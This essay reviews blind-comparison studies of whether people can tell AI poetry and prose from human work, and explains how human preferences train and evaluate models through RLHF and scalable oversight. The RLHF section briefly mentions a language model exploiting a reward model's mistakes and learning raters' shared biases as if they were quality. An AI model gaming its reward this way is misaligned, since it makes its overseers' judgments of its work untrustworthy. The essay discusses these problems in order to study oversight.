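# Human judgment as oversight when AI work cannot be told from expert human work

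## What a blind comparison shows, and how human judgments steer AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to judge what the system does and to correct it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight matters in training, evaluation and deployment because a failure at any stage carries over into the others. Developers already hand much of this work to other AI systems, which are cheaper and often more accurate than people. Xu and colleagues still see a need for human judgment because an AI overseer can share the blind spots of the system it monitors, deceptive text can fool it, and whether a system behaves as people intended depends partly on what people want.

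How well people judge AI work therefore matters a great deal. Researchers often study this with blind comparisons, in which evaluators judge works without knowing who or what made them. In many of these tests people cannot tell AI work from skilled human work, and in some they prefer the AI's. These results do not show that people can no longer check AI systems at all, because the ability to tell AI work from human work has little to do with the ability to check it for problems.

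### Three abilities

Source detection means saying whether a person or an AI made a work. Preference means saying which of two works is better, or which one the evaluator likes more. Error detection means finding what is false, broken or harmful in a work.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose human professionals write 100 short reports and an AI writes another 100. Ten in each set contain a serious mistake. Three readers read all 200 reports, first one at a time and then in pairs.

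| Reader | Names the right source | Prefers the AI report in a pair | Serious mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every figure and ignores style | 50% (chance) | 50% | 20 of 20 |
| Knows AI phrasing on sight and dislikes it | 100% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Enjoys smooth prose, which the AI writes more often | 50% | 70% | 0 of 20 |

The reader who checks figures could not tell AI work from human work, because both contain mistakes at the same rate and the mistakes give no clue to authorship. Yet this reader is the only one of the three worth hiring as an overseer. The reader who knows AI phrasing would identify the source every time but catch none of the mistakes.

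Finding mistakes in a text and recognizing that an AI wrote it are logically separate abilities, but in practice they can overlap. If an AI makes mistakes that people rarely make, such as citing a court case that does not exist, a reader who catches the mistake can also tell that an AI wrote the text. Detecting the source is also valuable in itself when the deception is the harm, as with fake customer reviews. Still, it is a mistake to measure one ability and report the result as a measure of the other.

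### How a blind comparison works

The experimenter collects human and AI works that answer the same brief, removes names and telltale formatting, and shuffles them. Evaluators then either see a single work and say whether a person or an AI made it, or see a pair and make a forced choice. In a test of source detection, they choose the work they think an AI made; in a test of preference, they choose the work they think is better.

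The forced choice guards against a bias that the single-work test allows. In the single-work test, an evaluator who answers "person" every time scores 100% on the human works, 0% on the AI works and 50% overall, without looking at any of them. In the forced choice, the evaluator sees one work of each kind and cannot answer "person" for both. Random order guards against the similar habit of favouring whichever work comes first.

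People also seem to be better at comparing work than at scoring it. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, some by a rubric (a fixed list of criteria worth points) and some in pairs. The researchers had prompted one AI model to write at three levels of quality, so they could check the judgments against the intended order. Individual paired judgments matched that order 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores. When the researchers combined the judgments into a ranking for each task, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for pairs and 0.15 for rubrics, and judging in pairs took less than half the time. The paired rankings were nearly right even though a third of the individual choices were wrong, because many of the mistakes cancelled out. Since all the answers came from one AI model, the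 result applies to telling better AI work from worse, not to comparing AI work with an expert's.

### Reading the numbers

An evaluator who guesses between two options is right half the time, so the chance level is 50%. An evaluator who reliably scores well below 50% does see a difference between the works but draws the wrong conclusion from it, for instance by assuming that the better poem must be the human one.

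Researchers often report preferences as an odds ratio, which in these comparisons is the odds of choosing the AI work over the human work. If evaluators pick the AI work in 60 of 100 pairs, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

Agreement between evaluators needs a correction, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The usual measure is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

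*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time about which AI output was better. If chance alone would give 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.45, a little under half of the way from chance to full agreement. Even a high kappa would not show that evaluators are right. Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface features, which may have little to do with quality.

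The commonest misreading concerns the phrase "not better than chance". It usually means that a statistical test failed to rule out guessing, and small studies fail to rule out nearly everything. Suppose evaluators truly are right 56% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)) / (0.56 − 0.50)]² ≈ 540

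independent judgments. With only 20 judgments, the evaluators would have to get 15 right before the test counted them as better than chance, and people with a true accuracy of 56% manage that about 7% of the time. The other 93% of such studies would report that people cannot tell.

Twenty readers who judge 27 texts each produce 540 judgments, but those judgments are not fully independent. A reader who is good at the task will be right repeatedly, so the judgments carry less information than their number suggests. An accuracy of 56% hardly matters when one reader judges one text, but the majority vote of 101 readers with that accuracy would be right nearly nine times in ten if they erred independently. Only a large study can distinguish such a weak signal from no signal.

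### What the recent studies of source detection found

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people had to tell AI text, images or voices from human ones. Ramos selected the studies by searching the Scopus database, which returned 22,541 records, and screening the 1,200 ranked most relevant.

In 17 of the 30 studies, with 2,285 participants, the researchers expressed no confidence that people did better than chance. In six studies, with 916 participants, they reported that people did better than chance. The remaining seven took no clear position. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 67% in the 17 studies and from 61% to 100% in the six, where the 100% came from two poets. Sample size partly explains the overlap between the two groups, since the 67% came from six evaluators and the 61% from 250.

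Ramos also turned the results into 34 separate estimates with 95% confidence intervals. Eight intervals lie wholly above 50% and one wholly below. The other 25 include 50%, and many are wide. For example, one result in the review, an accuracy of 54% among 20 evaluators, has an interval of roughly 33% to 73%, which is consistent with both guessing and respectable skill. The method is cautious because it uses the number of evaluators, not the number of judgments, as the sample size. Two raters who classified application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy therefore count as a sample of two, and even their interval does not exclude guessing.

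Text was the hardest to tell apart from human work. All three voice studies produced intervals above chance, as did three of the seven image estimates, but only two of the 24 text estimates did. One of those two came from people who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot. They were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for participants in the same study who had no warning, so these tests partly measure whether people are looking for AI.

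Ramos did not compute a pooled accuracy because the studies differ too much in design, participants and outcomes for an average to be meaningful. The search used a single database, which may miss preprints and some computer science venues, and it stopped well short of the full list of records. With text, most people in most of these settings seem to do little better than chance, and many of the studies were too small to show how much better. In seven studies of essays, manuscripts and application statements, the sort of text readers use to judge a writer's competence, accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%.

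All of this concerns whether evaluators can tell AI work from human work. Ramos did not collect data on whether the same evaluators noticed flaws in the works. Ramos also doubts that authorship is the right thing to ask about, because whether a paper's methods are reasonable does not depend on who wrote the sentences. That position is sensible, but it depends on readers still being able to assess the methods.

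### How preferences become a training signal

Preference has a practical importance that source detection lacks, because AI developers train on it, using a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that nobody could write down as a formula, so they showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

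Christiano and colleagues were attracted to the method because people need only *recognise* good behaviour, not demonstrate it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the same intuition for language models, that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plainly true of a backflip, but it is an assumption for a legal memo or a medical recommendation that reads like an expert's. Blind comparison studies are one way to test it.

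Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a general-purpose language model with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the model trained to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt, which the researchers broke up into pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

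P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer leads by one point, it has a 73% chance, and if it leads by three points, it has a 95% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both leaves the chances the same. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to predict who will win.

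Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the choices people made. For each pair, training computes a penalty from the two scores, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). When the chosen answer scores one point higher, the penalty is about 0.31. When it scores one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31, and the adjustment is larger. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers in place of the labelers. The language model is then trained to write answers that score highly. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a separate penalty from the score when the language model drifted too far from its starting version, because it will otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes.

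This procedure does not check whether an answer is correct. The reward r is the number that best fits people's choices, whatever their reasons. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, rather than correct, and that both answers in a pair can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Error detection affects RLHF only if the labeler finds the error and bases the choice on it.

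Christiano and colleagues allowed for one kind of mistake, random error, which favours no particular kind of work. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however large the gap in scores. Collecting more judgments helps against this kind of error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study that trained models to write summaries, a majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' own choices 77% of the time, up from 72% for single labelers. Voting does not correct a systematic bias that labelers share, and the reward model learns to score that bias as if it were quality.

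RLHF is now one of several stages in refining a language model, which Lambert says also include imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. AI judges supply many of the preferences, at less than a cent per judgment, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgment. The mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is not public. Human preferences matter most where no program can check the answer, as in most of the writing and professional work in which people compare AI with experts.

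### The same judgments as a test

Developers also use human preferences to evaluate finished models. Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured success by how often labelers preferred their model's outputs to another model's. Labelers chose the largest InstructGPT model over the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and they also preferred an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On public leaderboards such as Arena, users vote between two answers. In GDPval, a test of professional tasks, experts compare two pieces of work.

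The same kind of people therefore produce the training data and grade the result. If labelers overlook a certain kind of mistake in the first task, they will probably overlook it in the second, and the model will appear to have improved. To guard against this, Ouyang and colleagues also used labelers who had produced none of the training data, though they came from the same suppliers. These labelers liked the new models about as much as the original ones did. The researchers also measured some things that preference leaves out. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the source text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The preferred models were also more accurate in this case, but a separate measurement was needed to show it.

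### Supervising systems that outperform their supervisors

When evaluators cannot tell AI work from an expert's, the harm to oversight depends on which of their judgments fail. Failing only to identify the source might do very little harm, as with the reader who checked every figure. A preference for smooth prose does more harm because it steers training. Failing to detect errors does the most, because training and testing then both lack accurate judgments to rely on. Which of these describes real evaluators is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between a poem and a pull request (a proposed change to software).

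The research field that works on this problem is called scalable oversight, and the term's meaning has shifted. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with supervisors who know the right answer but have little time. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a stray phone. The people in the office could settle every doubtful case, but nobody wants to answer the robot's questions all day, so it has to behave well with only occasional checks. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were concerned with how people can supervise an AI that may be better than they are at most of what a task requires. In that case the supervisor may not know the right answer, and more time might not help.

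A remedy for this problem is hard to test if nobody can tell whether it worked. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts score the result only at the end. A first, simplified trial used an answer key instead of experts. Participants answered difficult exam questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. They reached 75% accuracy, compared with 57% on their own and 66% for the chatbot at its best. Published estimates put experts at about 90%.

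Four years later, the methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production. Sandwiching also depends on an expert or an answer key to score the outcome. Bowman and colleagus hope to develop methods reliable enough that experts are eventually no longer needed. Until then, someone has to be able to find the mistakes, and it is an open question whether experts can do so where AI work already passes for an expert's.

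## Poems judged by non-expert readers

Porter and Machery (2024) set the terms of this debate with *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, which reports two experiments with people who seldom read poems. The AI poems came from ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have long superseded, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI writes verse now but better evidence of how readers misjudge poems.

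Earlier results were mixed. Porter and Machery cite a 2021 experiment in which readers could tell poems by GPT-2, a much weaker model, from human poems unless a person had first selected the model's best ones. But *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, cites a 2018 test of an even older system in which accuracy was 53%, close to chance.

### Who wrote the poem

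Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and Dorothea Lasky, the only one still living. They asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, regardless of quality. Each of 1,634 American participants then read one poet's five poems and the five imitations in random order, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one.

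Readers were right in 46.6% of the 16,340 judgments. They judged ChatGPT's imitations to be human-written more often than the real poets' poems. The five poems least often judged human-written were all by real poets, and four of the five most often judged human-written were by ChatGPT.

Readers' accuracy of 46.6% was 3.4 percentage points below the 50% expected from guessing. For a single reader, that gap would be indistinguishable from chance, but over 16,340 judgments, pure guessing would land within about 0.8 points of 50% in 95 cases out of 100. Readers therefore did see some difference between the poems, but they interpreted it the wrong way round, so reversing all their answers would have raised their accuracy to 53.4%.

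However, each reader's judgments were mostly noise, and the shared cue influenced them only slightly. Agreement between readers, measured with a version of kappa for large groups, was 0.005, barely above zero.

### Which poems readers liked

In the second experiment, 696 other people used seven-point scales to rate ten of the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, wit and originality. Porter and Machery told some that a human poet had written every poem, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing about authorship.

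On overall quality, the AI poems scored about one point higher than the human ones, and every AI poem beat every human poem. The gap was widest for rhythm, and only originality showed no clear difference. The attribution labels had the opposite effect, as they do in studies of prose. Readers who believed that an AI had written the poems rated them 0.8 points lower than readers who believed that a poet had.

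This experiment drew on less material than the first. It used only five human poems, by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the AI poems imitated the other five poets. Readers therefore never compared a poet's work with an imitation of the same poet. They compared a real Eliot with an imitation of Whitman, for example.

### Why the easier poem passed for human

Porter and Machery base their explanation on how easy the AI poems are to understand. The imitation of Plath is obviously about sadness, and the imitation of Whitman is obviously about the beauty of nature. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", one of the real poems, mocks a newspaper that no longer exists, likens its readers to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. In their account, casual readers get more out of the easy poems and so like them more. These readers also expect to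 like human poetry better than AI poetry, so they take liking a poem as a sign that a person wrote it. When a poem is hard, they conclude that it makes no sense and that a machine wrote it.

The evidence for that last step comes from the optional explanations participants gave for their answers in the first experiment. They wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems.

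There is also good evidence that readers are more likely to call a poem human when they like it. When Porter and Machery controlled for readers' ratings of the poems, the tendency to call AI poems human disappeared. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked again at the data from the 230 readers who had received no label. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that the reader called it human rose by 11.5 percentage points, after controlling for each reader's general habits and how readers generally regarded each poem. The effect was the same size for AI and human poems, and it was no weaker among readers who write poetry.

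Liking misled these readers because they rated the AI poems higher for quality (5.30) than the human ones (4.18). If the same slope between quality ratings and calling a poem human applies between poems, that gap alone would make readers call AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often than human poems. The actual difference was about 6 points (61% against 55%), so readers may also have picked up on a real clue to authorship that their liking outweighed.

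Chen and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect. Readers rated each poem before naming its author, but the consent form had mentioned authorship, so some may have decided who wrote the poem while reading and rated it accordingly. The size of the gap is consistent with this, since readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI, about the same difference as an explicit label makes. Readers may also have wanted their two answers to agree. The same link appears with pictures. In an online test with 50 pictures and more than 11,000 respondents, people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and this held equally for AI-made and human-made favourites.

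The weakest part of the account is the claim that readers like the poems because they are easy. Porter and Machery did not measure how hard readers found each poem, and they did not rewrite any poem to make it harder. The best support comes from an experiment without AI. In 2015 Lamb and colleagues had lay judges rate 90 human poems. A third came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, a third from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and a third from an online forum for beginners, where the researchers picked poems that had received no praise. According to Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, the judges' quality ratings had a correlation of −0.33 with the standing of the place where each poem had appeared, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. For novelty ratings the correlation was 0.38. The judges apparently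 noticed that the professional poems were unusual and liked them less. A magazine's standing reflects only its editors' opinions, but the pattern matches the one Porter and Machery describe.

### Davis's objection

*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, finds no original thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems, with one arguable exception. One of the poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another began with a stanza by Dickinson, so readers had some reason to call those two human.

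Davis also showed that the poems are easy to tell apart. A reader who answered "AI" whenever a poem was a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB, and "human" otherwise, would be right on about 88% of the AI poems and about 88% of the human ones. Davis devised this rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them. The rule was still right on 85% of 702 poems from an anthology, but those were all human, and nobody has tested it on new AI poems.

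This makes the word "indistinguishable" in Porter and Machery's title wrong if it is meant to describe the poems. The finding about readers still stands, and is arguably worse, because they scored 46.6% when a cue in plain view could have given them 88%. Porter and Machery also found a hint, short of their own threshold for significance, that readers took full rhyme as a sign of a human author. In fact, 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the human ones.

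The choice of poems is a more serious problem for the preference result, because the AI's lead in the ratings could shrink or vanish with more accessible human poems. Davis points out that these poets are mostly difficult and did not write for a mass audience, and suspects that Longfellow, Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better. Porter and Machery also skipped each poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used. This made readers less likely to recognize a poem, but it may also have removed the most likeable ones. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which a modern reader might well mistake for machine-generated gibberish. The poet Jen Benka, in Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry’s Death*, adds that the website is not a reliable source and that seven of the ten poets were born in the nineteenth century or earlier.

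About 90% of the 1,634 participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all. Porter and Machery found that experience with poetry made no difference to accuracy, apart from a tiny advantage for people who had seen some of the poems before. But only about 160 participants read poetry more than a few times a year, and reading poems regularly is very different from writing or editing them, so the study does not show how well experts would do.

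Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of why readers liked the AI poems, and thinks that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem can be reasonable. The taste is not new. Davis recalls an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, published in 1929, in which students commented on thirteen unsigned poems. Several praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

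### Poets, scholars and students

Experts seem to notice what lay readers miss, but the most quoted evidence for this comes from only two poems and two expert readers. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, spent three and a half months on an 18-line poem about ageing and memory. GPT-5 then wrote one in under a minute from the same starting point, a line from a television drama. Holyoak (2026), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, gave both poems, unsigned, to an established poet and critic and to an award-winning young poet. Both identified the AI poem. One found it bland and the other called it a closed system of platitudes, and both took the greater variety of Holyoak's poem as a sign of a human author.

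The 100% in Ramos's review comes from these two poets, which is too little evidence to tell how often poets are right. Two people tossing coins would both be right a quarter of the time, and two correct answers out of two are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 34%. Both poets also judged the same pair of poems, and a different pair could have fooled them both. Their reasons are more informative, because they describe real features of the two texts. Holyoak notes that experts and lay readers alike infer that a person wrote a poem because they like it. The experts got the right answer because they like complexity. If the human poem had been plain, or the AI poem intricate, the same inference might have been wrong.

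Larger studies from 2026 give a mixed picture:

- Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026), in *POEMetric*, had seven poets and literary scholars rate 58 poems by humans and by seven AI models. The models had to write in the same fixed forms as the human poets, so a rule like Davis's would have been little help. The experts could still tell the human poems apart and rated them higher overall, although they recognized some of them.
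- In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five people majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Out of a possible 80 points, the human poems averaged 48.8 and GPT-5.2's unaided poems 26.2. When the researchers guided the model on features of form, its poems reached 45.0, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.
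- Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, coached GPT-4 for seven months, as one would a student in a poetry workshop. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged its Hebrew poems alongside those of well-known poets. They called 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems human.
- Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, tested 16 readers with some knowledge of English poetry. They were right about 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones, which came from 11 contemporary authors, not from the canon.

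A humanities education does not seem to be enough to tell AI poems from human ones. Practising poets and literary specialists do better, at least against a model that nobody has coached, but none of these groups is large. The results of Biswas and colleagues resemble Porter and Machery's, with modern poems and newer models, but with only 16 participants, they could be due to chance. The results from Korea and Israel suggest that trained readers may lose any advantage they have when someone tries to remove the signs they rely on.

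### A shared wrong cue

Readers in these studies mistakenly took ease of reading as evidence that a human wrote the poem. Enjoying an easy poem is not itself a mistake, and nobody was looking for errors. A similar mistake would matter much more if evaluators took ease of reading as evidence that a legal argument is sound, but the poetry studies did not test that.

The readers shared a bias that voting cannot correct. About 163 readers judged each poem in the first experiment, and the pooled ranking still put poems by real poets at the bottom and mostly ChatGPT poems at the top. Guessing would not have produced a consistent order, and more judgments from readers like these would only reinforce the wrong one. Giving more weight to confident readers would not have helped either, since Porter and Machery found that readers were slightly more often wrong when they felt surer.

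Davis expects that readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind. That is plausible, because the examples would have shown them whether rhyme suggests a human or an AI author. But someone has to know the right labels already. The experimenters can easily label authorship, since they know where they got the poems, but labelling work as correct or incorrect is much harder.

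## Literary prose judged by writers and by general readers

The poetry studies tested very few people who write seriously. The comparison is better for prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of texts to trained writers and ordinary readers. They wanted to know whether AI imitations could compete with the authors they imitate, which matters in copyright lawsuits. The trained writers preferred human prose by a wide margin until the researchers retrained the AI, after which they preferred the AI's prose.

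### Imitating fifty authors

The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Three writers imitated each of 50 well-known authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway, producing 150 excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage, and they had to write a new version of that passage from the summary. The researchers paid them $75 per excerpt and set no deadline.

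GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same brief. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the original passage. They left the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human versions.

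The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged the excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work. Judges chose the better-written excerpt in a pair or, with the author's real passage in front of them, the one closer to its style. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for 10,920 judgments in all.

### What the two groups chose

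| Readers and AI version | Better written: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Closer in style: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General readers, prompted AI | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The percentages are a better guide than the odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than they are. If readers pick the AI excerpt in 70 of 100 pairs, they choose it 2.3 times as often as the human one. Chakrabarty and colleagues' statistical model divides the AI excerpt's odds of winning (70/30) by the human excerpt's (30/70), which gives 5.4, the square of the simple ratio. The percentages they report for fine-tuned AI fit this arithmetic, and the same conversion gives the percentages for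 prompted AI. Trained readers chose the human excerpt between two and a half and three times as often as the prompted AI one, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as a six- to eightfold preference for human writing.

That is still a strong preference, and it conflicts with the general readers' choices. A developer who had asked only general readers would have concluded that prompted AI already wrote slightly better than trained writers. The general readers' preference for AI is small but probably not due to chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

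The trained readers' 58% preference for fine-tuned prose is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. The fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count combines both groups of readers, and general readers made seven of every eight judgments.

### A lean without agreement

General readers leaned towards AI as a group but barely agreed with one another about any given pair. For writing quality with prompted AI, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Under the kappa formula, these values imply that two trained readers would agree on a pair about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance, and two general readers about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance.

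Readers can lean towards AI as a group without agreeing on which pairs the AI did better in. Suppose every reader ignored the text and used a weighted coin that picked the AI excerpt 57% of the time. The group would lean towards AI as much as the general readers did, but kappa would be zero because one reader's choice would not help predict another's. The lean is an average over all pairs, so it doesn't show whether readers favoured the AI excerpt in the same pairs, which is what kappa depends on.

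The general readers were probably not answering at random. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who rushed, and they attribute the low agreement to differences in taste. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) analysed 1,471 stories judged by 101 critics, students and lay readers. They similarly argue that studies of AI fiction contradict each other largely because readers value different things.

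One general reader's vote is almost no evidence of which of two particular excerpts is better. Thousands of such votes do show the group's overall preference, and a reward model trained on them would learn that preference.

### Judging quality or recognizing AI

Fine-tuning removed most of the features that make AI prose recognizable, such as frequent clichés. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it flagged no human excerpts. The trained readers' preference for human writing also disappeared with fine-tuning. They may have had that preference because they recognized and disliked AI phrasing, not because they were better judges of prose.

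Chakrabarty and colleagues found that when the AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, trained readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high score from Pangram, an AI-text detector. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect before fine-tuning and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pangram flagged nearly every prompted excerpt and no human one, so its score is almost equivalent to authorship. The odds that trained readers would choose an excerpt fell by a factor of about 7.5 from the lowest score to the highest and by a factor of about 7.7 from human to AI authorship, so the first figure mostly repeats the second. Clichés and the two other stylistic features in the analysis together accounted for only about a quarter of the effect, so most of what the trained readers disliked remains unexplained.

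The writers' agreement on quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 once the signs of AI were gone, which counts against the idea that they had only been spotting AI. If they had been, they should then have had little to agree about. They still shared a standard, and by that standard the AI excerpt was often better.

A cliché is a fault in a story whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a reader who marks it down is judging quality, even if the cliché also reveals the source. The most likely explanation is that the trained readers had a real standard, which the prompted AI excerpts failed in obvious ways and the fine-tuned ones mostly met. It would help settle the question to ask readers which excerpt an AI had written, and to remove only the clichés from the prompted excerpts and have them judged again, but the researchers did not run either test.

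Besides removing bad habits, fine-tuning gave the model on average 583 times as much of each author's text to learn from as the brief contained. The writers had to work from the brief and whatever they had read before, so the contest in style was rather unequal.

The excerpts were also too short to have much of a plot, and AI fiction may be weaker in plot. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes research at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind on more than 50,000 AI-generated stories. The researchers found that AI stories over-explain their themes and have tidy, single-track plots, while human stories leave the characters' choices more morally ambiguous. Readers would have little chance to notice these differences in 450 words.

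### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) uses the same excerpts and the same 28 writers, this time with 131 general readers. Because of this overlap, it is not an independent replication. Each pair was decided by majority vote, which pushes percentages away from 50%. The writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs with prompted AI, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of pairs after fine-tuning. General readers preferred the AI excerpt in 56% of pairs with prompted AI and in 69% after fine-tuning.

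Both groups had to explain their choices. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organized and was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The writers gave longer explanations, pointed to particular lines more often, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the characters' motives. In one pair of excerpts, a writer praised one for its idiosyncratic, internet-soaked voice. A general reader had to reread it and chose the other because its language was simple.

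These general readers seem to have preferred text that was easy to read, much as the readers of poetry did. One of the writers also admitted later to having looked mainly for readability, and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one.

In interviews a few weeks after the judging, 21 of the writers learned that some of the excerpts were AI-generated. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognizing AI writing. Many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their own expertise.

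Chakrabarty and Dhillon probably strengthened this reaction by how they prepared the writers for the interviews. They sent each writer 15 pairs to review beforehand, ten in which a judge had preferred the AI excerpt to the writer's own and five in which the writer had preferred the AI excerpt to a colleague's. They included no pairs in which the human excerpt had won, although the same writers had usually chosen the human excerpt over one from prompted AI. A random sample would have given the writers a fairer picture of their own judgment.

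### Short stories with true and false labels

The only thing that changed between the judging and the interviews was that the writers learned where the excerpts came from. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University directly tested the effect of knowing a text's source in *Bot or not*, published in 2026 in *Judgment and Decision Making*.

In the first experiment, each participant read one short story, written either by a person or by ChatGPT. Half were told that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Participants rated the ChatGPT stories 6% better and 8% more absorbing, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). But they rated a story higher on both counts if they believed that a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026)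 reports that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that readers took for human work.

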